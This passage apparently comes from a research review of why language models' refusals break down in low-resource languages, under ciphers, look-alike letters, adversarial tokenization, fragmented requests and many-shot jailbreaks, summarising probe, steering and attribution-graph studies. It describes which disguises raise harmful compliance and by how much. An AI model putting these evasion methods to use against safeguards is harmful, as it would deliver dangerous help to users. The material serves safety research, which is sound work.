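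s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score of a language is the average of s over all its prompts. It is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. The table compares it with how often each model complied with harmful requests:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B score | Compliance | Qwen2.5-7B score | Compliance | Gemma-2-9B score | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
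| English | 0.496 | 1.9% | 0.389 | 9.6% | 0.306 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.218 | 3.5% | 0.241 | 13.5% | 0.288 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9% | 0.196 | 14.9% | 0.283 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0% | 0.214 | 21.0% | 0.276 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9% | 0.288 | 74.0% | 0.230 | 56.6% |

English has the highest score in every model, and in Gemma the ranking of these five languages is exactly what weak recognition predicts. But in Llama, Yoruba scores higher than German (0.317 versus 0.218), even though the model complies with far more harmful requests in Yoruba (82.9% versus 3.5%). Qwen has the same mismatch.

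Wang and colleagues reply that the Yoruba activations are "compact but poorly-separated", which gives them a moderate score. This is possible because the score depends on relative distances. If a = 2 and b = 3, the score is 0.33, while a = 8 and b = 10 gives 0.2, even though the second pair of groups is farther apart. But if closer groups can get a higher score, the score is also weak evidence that poor separation causes the failures. The distance between the groups along the refusal direction would be a better measure.

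Ivanova's scores for Qwen2.5-14B fit the explanation better:

| Language | Silhouette score | 95% confidence interval | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 0.345–0.377 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 0.155–0.195 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | not reported | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 0.061–0.082 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 0.045–0.061 | 87.9% |

Only Tajik and Bashkir are out of order, and they are close on both measures. But Yoruba scores 0.085 here and 0.288 in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, while English scores about the same in both. So the result for a language may depend heavily on the model or on where researchers measure it.

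Both studies measured separation in the template tokens, at the layer where they extracted the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues found that activations just before the response cluster according to whether the model refuses. If a model rarely refuses Bashkir requests for any reason, the activations for harmful and harmless ones will tend to look alike there. Low separation could therefore result from weak refusal rather than cause it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is "downstream" in a process that begins with recognizing harm.

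### Does the harm signal survive translation?

Aziz and colleagues tested recognition more directly by using their pooled direction from high-resource languages to compute harm scores for requests in 23 languages. Averaged over three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. The harm scores still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. Scores were generally lower in low-resource languages, but this doesn't affect AUC, which depends only on how requests rank within a language.

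Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that the harmless prompts made this test too easy. They were ordinary instructions, which differ from harmful requests in topic and wording as well as in harm. Balani and Panda trained probes on English activations and applied them to nine other languages. In the easy version, the harmless prompts were again ordinary instructions. The hard version used XSTest, which has 250 safe requests that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe counterparts. Some of the AUCs were:

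| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The probes did little better than guessing on the hard Amharic prompts. This seriously weakens the claim that recognition survives in the lowest-resource languages.

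Translation quality probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts matched the English originals about equally well when translated back, but in Qwen the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Still, some safe requests use a word with a double meaning, such as "kill" in a request about killing a computer process. A translation could make such a request violent, and translating it back might hide the error.

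Tokenization may also contribute. Qwen splits Telugu into about eight tokens per English word, and languages with more splitting tended to have larger drops. Hindi is an exception, with about five tokens per word and a drop of only 0.069. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training data.

The English probe might also miss harm that the model represents along a different direction in Amharic. *Minionese* avoided this problem by training separate probes for 18 languages, in Llama-3.1-8B and the same two models. The probes reached an AUC of at least 0.85 in Swahili and Hindi but approached chance in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu. The models may therefore represent the harm in Swahili requests in a way that an English probe doesn't detect.

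*Minionese* made its harmless prompts by replacing the harmful phrase, for example changing "inciting violence" to "encouraging peace". This keeps the sentence structure but removes the alarming words, so its probes may partly detect vocabulary rather than harm. Training a Swahili probe on safe requests that sound dangerous would show how much of the harm signal remains without that vocabulary cue.

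Refusal rates on harmless requests also help show whether a model recognizes harm in a given language. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones. The model can evidently refuse in Yoruba, but its refusals depend little on whether a request is harmful, which suggests that it recognizes harm poorly in that language. Llama-3.1-8B refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili but only 0.8% of harmless ones, so it must have recognized at least some of the harm.

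### How Sarvam-30B recognizes harm and writes a refusal

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* makes a detailed case for weak execution. It examines Sarvam-30B, an open *mixture-of-experts* reasoning model for English and major Indian languages. Most of the model's layers contain 128 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and send each token through six of them. The researchers used 100 harmful requests, each with a matched harmless version, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

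The middle of the network represents these requests fairly independently of language. A probe identified the language with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, where guessing would give 17%. The harm directions at layer 11 were also nearly the same across languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indic languages and 0.95 among the Indic languages. The researchers conclude that the safety gap is not a failure to detect harm.

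They also compared the model's activations when it refused with those when it complied, at the point where it gave its verdict. The difference was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. Its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, near the output. Recognizing harm and writing the refusal therefore seem to happen largely in different layers and along different directions.

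The harm direction still controls refusal. Adding it at layer 10 in a single pass made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect disappeared before the output. When the researchers added it at every step of generation, Sarvam refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% interval 50% to 78%) and only 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same size restored about 13% of refusals. In a separate comparison of layers, adding the harm direction at the same layer and strength restored 80%, so the exact rate is uncertain.

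In the final layer, the experts push toward refusal and the attention component pushes against it. Halving the attention component's output restored 54% of refusals but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by 9%. Doubling the experts' output more than doubled perplexity and degraded the responses.

Differences in expert routing might explain why this late stage works less well in some languages. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use correlated most with harm. English shared five to seven of them with each Indic language at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18. This evidence is correlational, and the average overlap at layer 18 was no higher than chance. If no expert's use there correlated strongly with harm, the lists would be mostly noise and would differ even if the routing were the same. Sending Indic requests through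 the English experts would test this more directly.

### The same direction with a smaller gap

The 65% recovery doesn't fit well with a failure only in the later layers. Those layers could often produce refusals once the signal was strong enough, as with Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B.

Sarvam's harm signal was in fact weaker outside English. The difference between harmful and harmless requests had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indic languages. A cosine ignores this, because it compares only where two vectors point. Suppose the first entry of an activation tracks harm and the second tracks language:

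| Language | Harmless average | Harmful average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 1) | (8, 1) | (6, 0) |
| Hindi | (2, 5) | (6, 5) | (4, 0) |

The two differences have a cosine of 1, but the Hindi difference is only two-thirds as large, close to the ratio measured in Sarvam. If the model refuses when the first entry exceeds 7, it refuses the average harmful request in English but answers the average harmful request in Hindi. A probe with a cutoff of 4 would correctly label both as harmful. Adding 2 to the first entry of the Hindi activation would raise it to the English level and restore the refusal.

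Weaker refusal could be called weak recognition, because the harm signal is too small, or weak execution, because the model doesn't act on a signal that a probe can easily read. Choosing between these labels is less useful than knowing whether raising the signal to its English level would restore refusal. It probably would for many of Sarvam's failures, but the experiment increased the signal by a fixed amount instead of matching it to the English level.

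### What the second model confirmed

The researchers repeated part of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indic languages on average, compared with 7% in English. The overlap between languages' harm-related experts again peaked in the middle layers and fell to chance level by the output. Experts in the late layers again pushed toward refusal, and attention opposed them with about equal strength.

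The interventions were less useful in this model. Amplifying the experts raised refusals by 24 percentage points, to 59%, but further amplification garbled the output. Reducing the opposing attention didn't change perplexity, and had barely changed it in Sarvam. The paper describes both the near-perpendicular directions and an attention intervention that works while barely changing perplexity as specific to particular models.

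The researchers ran Qwen3 without written reasoning, so they couldn't test whether its refusal also develops over many steps of generation. Sarvam may be unusual in this respect. Even for Indic requests, 90–95% of the characters in its reasoning were basic Latin, which suggests that it reasoned mostly in English.

### Two contrasts with the same name

The Sarvam results conflict less than they seem to with Wang and colleagues' evidence for a shared refusal direction, because the studies use "refusal direction" for different things:

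| Study | Name of the direction | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Refusal direction | Harmful and harmless prompts |
| Aziz and colleagues | Harmfulness direction | Harmful and harmless prompts |
| *Decided Upstream, Written Late* | Harm axis | Harmful and harmless prompts |
| *Decided Upstream, Written Late* | Refusal direction | Refused and answered requests |
| *Minionese* | Refusal direction | Refused and answered requests, in English |

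Wang and colleagues' refusal direction is closer to Sarvam's harm axis than to Sarvam's refusal direction. Both studies found that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts has a similar direction across languages, and that pushing along that direction changes refusals. Both also found signs that the two kinds of prompts are less clearly separated outside English. The studies differ mainly on whether a smaller but readable difference counts as a failure to detect harm.

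The agreement may not extend to the lowest-resource languages. Oppong and colleagues measured how much of the English direction appears in another language's difference between harmful and harmless prompts:

retained share = (length in other language / length in English) × cosine

For Swahili in Llama, the retained share was 27.3% and the cosine was 0.463, so the Swahili difference was about 59% as long as the English one and pointed in a partly different direction. In the other 11 combinations of model and language, the directions barely aligned and the retained share was below 10%. Sarvam's pattern, in which the directions are parallel but the gaps are smaller, may therefore not hold for every language.

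### When a stronger harm signal isn't enough

Aziz and colleagues also tried to repair the failures. They calibrated a classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, then added the harm direction to requests it labeled harmful and removed it from the rest. In the low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

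The remaining failures differed between models:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Not refused, classifier missed the harm | Not refused, despite the added direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6% | 12.0% | 25.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.8% | 8.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 25.9% | 26.2% |

In Gemma, nearly all the remaining failures came from the classifier. In Qwen, about two-thirds occurred after the classifier had flagged the request and the method had added the refusal direction. In the extreme case of Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful requests, but 52.1% of all harmful requests received the added direction and still were not refused. This is the clearest evidence for weak execution, though adding the direction more strongly might have worked on some of these requests.

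*Minionese* found mostly mixed failures, in which both the harm and refusal signals were weak. Some of the lowest-resource languages failed at recognition, and no language failed only at execution. But weak recognition alone doesn't easily explain the differences between languages. If it were the main cause, languages with stronger harm signals should also have stronger refusal signals. They tended to in Qwen (r = 0.53), but in Llama (r = −0.68) and Aya (r = −0.79) they tended to have weaker ones.

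In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose that harmful requests in some languages fail to reach the pathways that support refusal. They identified neurons that contribute to refusals, then linked those in neighboring layers into pathways if they became active together or affected one another. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused more reliably in languages that shared more of these pathways with English.

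To test the shared pathways, the researchers replaced their activations with averages from harmless requests. On one benchmark, unsafe answers outside English rose from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama and from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3, while disrupting the same number of random pathways had almost no effect. Oddly, disrupting all of each language's safety pathways, including the shared ones, raised Qwen3's rate less, to 82.7%. Refusal depends on the neurons in these pathways, but they may help the model recognize harm, write the refusal, or both.

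### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Balani and Panda suggest testing whether harmful and harmless requests in low-resource languages become easier to separate when an English harm direction is added to the model's activations. Adding the same vector to every request shifts both groups equally, so it can't change their separation at that layer and could only help through its effects on later layers.

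A better experiment would pair each Amharic request with its English version. Researchers would measure how far the English request's activation extends along the harm direction at the last token, then set the Amharic activation to the same value along that direction and leave the rest unchanged. They would do the same for safe requests that sound dangerous, and native speakers would check the translations. If refusals rose to the English rate for harmful requests only, a weak harm signal was probably the main problem. If they didn't rise, the problem is probably in later steps, unless the English direction doesn't represent harm in Amharic. Repeating the test with a direction learned from Amharic requests would help rule that out.

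The reverse test would be to replace the harm values of English requests with those of their Amharic versions. If the model then answered harmful English requests about as often as Amharic ones, the weaker harm signal in Amharic would be enough to explain the gap in refusals.

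## What happens inside a model when a harmful request is encoded or fragmented?

Users can also disguise a request in English, by writing it in a cipher, replacing letters with look-alike symbols or breaking words in unusual places. The model has to recover the message before it can recognize any harm in it, and this can go wrong in three ways:

1. The model never decodes the text, so it neither recognizes the harm nor finds out what help the user wants.
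2. It decodes the text only while responding, so it recognizes the harm after it has started to help.
3. It decodes the text in time, but this doesn't trigger a refusal.

Only the last two are dangerous, because a model can't give specific help with a request it hasn't understood. But a failure to decode protects users only until someone sends the same text to a more capable model. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) scored how accurately five older models decoded harmless text, from 0 to 1. On a simple letter-shift cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 and Mistral Large 0.07.

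### How a model puts words back together

Most common English words are a single token, but unusual spellings and encoded strings usually split into several. The model then has to combine the pieces into a word, a process called *detokenization*. Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied this in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* by artificially splitting words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token. Near the end of the network, they compared the activation at the last piece with the activation for the intact word. A high cosine similarity meant the model had rebuilt the word.

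Some splits worked much better than others. The pieces "po" and "or" gave a similarity of 0.91 to "poor", while "err" and "or" gave only 0.48 to "error". Busigin and Pinter collected thousands of such pairs and copied the output of one component from the successful word into the failed one. They then measured how far the result moved toward the successful word:

share of gap closed = (similarity after copying − similarity before) / (similarity in the successful run − similarity before)

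The similarity averaged 0.43 before copying and 0.95 in the successful run. When the two words had the same last piece, copying the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap, raising the similarity to about 0.71. When the words had the same first piece, copying the attention output closed only 1%, but copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information from the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward part combines the two.

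In longer words, the middle pieces pass information along. The model had closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six pieces. The pieces played the same roles in all 12 models tested, though some models took up to ten layers. A probe on these early layers predicted which words the model would rebuild, with an AUC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. These figures come from only the best and worst fifths of the splits, so the probe would probably do worse on the splits in between.

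The method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it can't show how models assemble rare words, technical terms or names that always span several tokens. It also doesn't cover ciphers, where the pieces don't spell the word. Busigin and Pinter did not test harmful requests, so their results don't show whether a poorly assembled word weakens the harm signal.

Models can often understand fragmented text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their performance when the text was split at random, and 90.8% when it was split into single characters. Results in English may not hold in other languages, because *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found, as its title indicates, that robustness differs between languages.

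Changing how a harmful request is split into tokens can weaken a model's refusal more than its understanding of the request. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) changed these splits while keeping the text the same. On one benchmark, which scores how useful harmful answers are from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.023 to 0.275 in Llama 3, from 0.020 to 0.150 in Gemma 2 and from 0.015 to 0.214 in OLMo 2. The splits were chosen to make a compliant answer more likely, so an arbitrary split would usually raise the score less. The study measured only behavior, so it doesn't show whether the splits weakened the model's internal signal that a request is harmful or the connection between that signal and refusal.

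### A hidden word that the model spelled before recognizing the request

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, was late to decode a harmful request. The prompt spread the name of a weapon across an innocuous phrase and asked how to make one, without letting the model reason first. Claude wrote the word, gave some information about making the weapon, and then declined to continue.

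To find out why, the researchers built a *replacement model*, in which 30 million features replace the feed-forward layers. They used it to draw an *attribution graph*, a map of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The replacement model doesn't match Claude exactly, so they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in Claude itself.

When a user asked for the instructions directly, features for the weapon combined with the word "make" to activate features for making that weapon. Those features then activated features for harmful requests, which led the model to refuse.

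With the disguised prompt, Claude worked out the letters separately and in parallel. Each letter made matching outputs more likely, but the graph showed no point at which the letters combined into the concept of a weapon. Claude therefore spelled the word before representing its meaning, so it could not recognize the harm beforehand.

Writing the word wasn't enough to trigger a refusal either. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals became active, but only at about 30% and 10% of their highest levels on the direct request. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude had represented the weapon and the request for instructions without connecting them. Features for *making* the weapon became active only after Claude restated the request in its own answer, and then reached roughly 80% of their level on the direct request.

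The researchers tested this by activating one of the "making" features as soon as Claude had written the word. Doing so also activated the features for harmful requests and could cause an immediate refusal, whereas boosting more general features for the word never raised the chance of refusal above 6%. This is good evidence that the missing connection mattered, although the successful intervention set the feature to ten times its later activation.

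Claude kept answering for a while after making the connection. Once it had restated the request, it had about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal. Shortly afterwards, it switched in about 30% of completions, but once it had started to give specifics, it nearly always finished the clause or sentence. At the start of the next sentence, features that mark a new sentence combined with features for harmful requests to produce "However", followed by a refusal. The jailbreak worked somewhat better when the answer contained no sentence breaks.

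The results of turning off the new-sentence features were harder to interpret. Claude mostly refused directly, without "However", when its attention patterns were held fixed, but it kept complying when they could change. The features therefore seem to help start the refusal by changing attention patterns, and attribution graphs don't explain those changes.

### A disguise that increased refusals

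Anthropic researchers then tried an easier disguise, writing the letters of the weapon's name separately. They expected Claude to comply somewhat more readily than with a direct request, but it seemed to refuse more often. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, reports that Claude refused even when the user asked how to *detect* the weapon, and wrongly implied that the user had asked about creating one. Claude answered this harmless question when the weapon's name was in plain text or hidden across a phrase.

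In the new graph, features for the weapon connected directly to features for harmful requests, and features about making the weapon had no clear role. But one of the weapon features was more active on the plain question about detection, which Claude answered, so that feature alone can't explain the refusal. Tracing the harm features back led mostly to *error nodes*, which represent activity that the replacement model fails to reproduce. The researchers speculate that separated letters resemble jailbreaks Claude had learned to refuse, but they found no direct evidence of this.

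The interventions helped explain the mistaken wording. Suppressing refusal features led Claude to correctly describe the topic as detection. In its original answer, Claude had apparently combined the idea of the weapon with its tendency to refuse, and so named something it would normally refuse to help with.

A disguise can therefore make a model refuse more or less, depending on how the model processes it. This evidence comes from a few prompts and one model, so generalizing much further would be unwise. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published selected successes.

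### When failing to understand looks like safety

Tests that count only harmful answers can mistake confusion for good judgment. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, avoided this by recording failures to understand separately. The study gave five models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, 300 harmful requests in seven forms, for a total of 10,500 responses:

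| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Failure to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Added emoji | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Digits in place of letters, with emoji | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Digits, look-alike letters and emoji | 2.4% | 62.4% | 34.5% |
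| Encoded text | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

The remaining responses were too garbled or incomplete to classify. Encoding nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but it also more than halved the share of safe responses. Of the 343 requests that had received harmful answers in plain form, 299 were not understood once encoded, and only 34 received a safe response.

Mistral 7B is the clearest example of a model that failed to comply with encoded requests mainly because it misunderstood them. It complied with 91% of the plain requests and none of the encoded ones, 96.7% of which it misunderstood. Models often announced that they had decoded a message and then answered something unrelated. Given an encoded request for ransomware help, Mistral replied with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, responded safely to 83% of encoded requests and misunderstood 16.3%.

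Even a safe response doesn't always show that the model understood the request. Maddula counted short refusals as safe, and a model may refuse because the text looks suspicious. The study had no harmless encoded requests, which would have helped show whether models were refusing for that reason. The models ran with weights compressed to 4 bits, which may have made them worse at reading unusual text.

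The near-zero compliance rates may be slightly too low. A human annotator checked 29 responses that the automated judge had labeled as failures to understand, all from the three least readable forms, and judged two of them to be harmful compliance. If that rate held for all 2,048 such labels, the automated judge would have missed about 140 cases, compared with the 74 it found. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they are a reason for caution about differences between rates this low.

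### Measuring harm signals on encoded text

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, measured how a cipher affects a model's internal signals. In three small models, Frank identified an attention head, called a *gate*, that helps start the refusal process when the input is in plain text. Heads in later layers strengthen the signal. Frank then used a substitution cipher, which the prompt taught through examples, and measured the activations along a direction computed from sensitive and ordinary prompts:

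| Model | Plain text | Cipher | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 142.3 | 48.5 | 66% |

The scores use different scales, so only the drops are comparable. The Phi and Gemma tests used harmful requests, while the Qwen test seems to have used politically sensitive questions. Swapping the gate's activation also affected the signal much less under the cipher, with one measure of the gate's influence falling by about 99% in Phi and Gemma and 70% in Qwen. The models mostly treated the encoded requests as puzzles to solve.

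In Phi, encoded harmful requests looked like harmless ones at the gate in layer 13. Their score rose above that of harmless requests only in layers 24 to 29. Phi may have recognized the harm too late for the gate to use it. But the rise could also come from processing a cipher, so it doesn't show that Phi understood the request.

If the model did decode the request in these later layers, the result wouldn't reach the gate as the model continued processing the same input. Attention in layer 13 can read only what earlier layers have computed at the current and previous tokens, so it can't read a result from layer 24. But once the model writes the decoded request as text, that text passes through every layer, including layer 13. This might be why restating the request helped Claude recognize it.

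There is some evidence that decoding a cipher can take many layers. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in a letter-shift cipher, then translated its reasoning from its activations. The translations were most accurate in intermediate to late layers. But the result may not apply to ordinary models reading encoded requests, because Fang and Marks had trained the model to use the cipher and didn't measure harm.

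Frank also tried to restore refusals by inserting the gate's activation from the plain-text version of each request. In Phi, this raised refusals from 0 to 58 out of 120, according to an automated check without human validation. This suggests that Phi's later layers could still produce a refusal. It is not evidence that Phi had decoded the request, because the inserted activation came from plain text. The same approach restored no refusals in Qwen, but that result is less informative because Qwen refused only 9 of the 120 prompts even in plain text.

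As with other languages, a direction computed from plain English text might miss harm in encoded requests, so a low score could mean either that the model didn't recognize the harm or that the direction missed it. High scores can also mislead. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested probes trained on plain text in the moderation models Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. In one cipher, the probe flagged 77% of harmful requests, though Llama Guard blocked none of them. The probe was almost certainly responding to something other than harm, because the model from which Llama Guard was built couldn't decode that cipher at all.

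A standard significance test suggested that the probe worked on 17 of 19 encodings in Llama Guard and 12 in WildGuard. But harmful and harmless prompts differed in length, which the probe could use as a shortcut. After Zhang and colleagues corrected for this and other shortcuts, three encodings remained usable in each model. None was a true cipher, so it is still unknown whether these models recognize harm in ciphers without acting on it.

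The clearest result came from requests with invisible characters between the letters. Llama Guard and WildGuard blocked most of these, but about 8% of the harmful requests in Llama Guard and 7% in WildGuard produced a harm signal and still passed as safe. In these cases, the models seem to decode the request in time but not act on it, though the researchers didn't alter the signal to test whether the models could have used it. *HARC* found that in chat models, code-like requests can leave both the harm and refusal signals weak before the response begins.

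Tokenizers can split rare characters into bytes, the units in which computers store text, and a single byte may have no meaning on its own. No published study appears to have tracked a harm signal through a chat model's layers as the model reads such text. A useful experiment would give a model the same harmful requests in normal and byte-level tokens, check whether the model had rebuilt the words from the bytes, and then compare the harm signals.

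### Does reasoning first restore recognition?

A reasoning model can write down what a request means before it answers, and it has more opportunities to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that removing a refusal direction worked less reliably in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models, which suggests that the decision to refuse is less concentrated in one place.

The best evidence on recognition comes from requests whose meaning is split across fragments. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2026) divided harmful aims into fragments, none of which stated the whole aim, and asked 15 models to combine them. Without any surrounding text, the models responded safely to all the requests that stated the aim outright. The rate of safe responses fell to 60% when the aim was in two fragments, and to 52% when it was in four and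 the model also had to infer a missing link.

Difficulty combining the fragments doesn't seem to explain this drop. GPT-OSS-20B correctly reconstructed 95% to 100% of matching harmless aims, but responded safely to as few as 40% of the harmful ones. Fu and colleagues then varied how much the model reasoned and classified its failures from its written reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Safe response | Complied without recognizing harm | Complied with a warning |
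|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the model recognizing harm more often, but it also seemed better at acting on what it recognized. Assuming every safe response involved recognizing the harm, GPT-OSS-20B complied in about 74% of the cases it recognized at low effort and 12% at high effort. Some safe responses may have had other causes, however, because Fu and colleagues counted any answer that didn't fully achieve the harmful aim as safe. Written reasoning may also omit some of what influenced the answer.

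These fragments were in readable English, so the results might not apply to ciphers, where reasoning can also help the model decode a request it would otherwise misunderstand. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) found that reasoning might help Claude 3.7 Sonnet resist requests with simple encoding, but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests that had several layers of encoding. More reasoning can therefore make a model less safe if it improves the model's decoding more than its ability to recognize and refuse harmful requests.

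## How does the surrounding context move a request away from refusal?

A model that refuses a harmful request in plain English can still answer it when the context changes, such as when a user puts the request inside a role-play, after a long run of examples or next to an image. A common explanation is that the requests a model refuses have activations in a limited region of activation space, and the context moves a request's activation out of that region.

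### A line or a bounded region?

This account has two versions. In one, a line (in thousands of dimensions, a flat surface) separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the model refuses when an activation x falls on the harmful side. In the other, the model refuses when x is close enough to the activation of a typical refused request, c:

line: refuse if w · x > T

region: refuse if ‖x − c‖ < R

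Here w is a harm direction, ‖x − c‖ is the distance from x to c, and T and R are cutoffs. Under the line account, a context ends refusal only if it makes the model represent the request as harmless, whereas under the region account, enough movement in any direction ends refusal, so an input could be risky just because it is unfamiliar.

*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) argues that refusal corresponds to a region of activation space rather than a line. The study collected last-token activations from Vicuna-7B, a chat model that refuses most plainly worded harmful requests despite having no dedicated safety training, on 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 harmful ones and 3,951 from seven jailbreak methods. In a two-dimensional projection of these activations, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped in most layers, and jailbreak prompts lay mostly outside the harmful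 cluster. The overlap is weak evidence against a line, because groups that overlap in two dimensions may be easy to separate in the model's full 4,096.

In the full activation space, fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations fell inside a ball that contained 80% of the harmful activations. But jailbreak prompts are often longer and stranger than ordinary requests, which might be enough to put them outside the ball. Equally strange prompts that the model still refuses would make a better comparison.

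Gao and colleagues then shifted the activations of harmful requests by a distance r in random directions. The two accounts predict different results. Suppose a request is 2 units past the line. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has about 1/64 of its length along w, so a shift of 10 moves the request about 0.16 units toward or away from the line. Now suppose the request is 6 units from the center of a region of radius 10. A random shift is nearly perpendicular to the request's offset from the center, so a shift of 8 takes it to the edge, because √(6² + 8²) = 10.

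The refusal rate started above 99% and fell as r grew, dropping sharply between r = 10 and r = 20 in the first layer. This fits the region account, but the researchers counted a response as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot". A shift that garbled the output would therefore look like an escape from the region. In one of their examples, the model complied after a shift of 30, refused after a shift of 80 and complied again at 100, which would be unexpected if the region were a simple ball.

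Their defense provides a more direct test. It pulls extreme entries of an activation toward the average for harmful prompts:

x′ = μ + α tanh(β(x − μ))

Here x is a single entry, μ is its average, and α and β control how tightly the function squeezes it. After this edit, every jailbreak activation fell inside the ball, but the model still didn't refuse all the requests:

| Jailbreak method | Refused before the edit | Refused after the edit |
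|---|---|---|
| Suffix tailored to each request | 5.3% | 98.2% |
| Rewriting by another model | 28.2% | 91.5% |
| Readable prompts from a genetic search | 2.5% | 20.8% |

About 79% of the requests in the last row were inside the ball, but the model still didn't refuse them. Being in the region, at least as Gao and colleagues measured it, isn't enough to produce a refusal. The edited model also answered harmless questions about as well as before. If the edit pulled those questions into the ball too, being inside it can't be what triggers refusal.

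### Drift as examples accumulate

In *many-shot jailbreaking*, a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions before asking the one they want answered. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how the activation for a fixed harmful request moved in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as they added examples. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to harmful and harmless prompts without any examples. They then projected the request's last-token activation onto the top two directions.

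With one example, the request stayed among the harmful prompts. With 16, it was in a separate cluster on the harmless side, and the clusters for 2, 4 and 8 examples fell between these in order. It was sensible to choose the two directions in advance, so that the examples couldn't influence them. But the plot wouldn't show movement into a part of activation space that neither harmful nor harmless prompts normally occupy, so it can't show whether the request moved into the harmless region or left both regions.

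Chen and colleagues call the drift "near-linear", but they judge this from the plot and give no measure of fit. If every example added the same displacement, going from 8 to 16 examples would move the activation eight times as far as going from 1 to 2. They found the clusters in the right order, which doesn't establish that the distances scale this way.

Their theory is that each example acts like a small step of fine-tuning on harmful answers. For N examples, it gives:

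displacement ≈ −(η/N) × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N)

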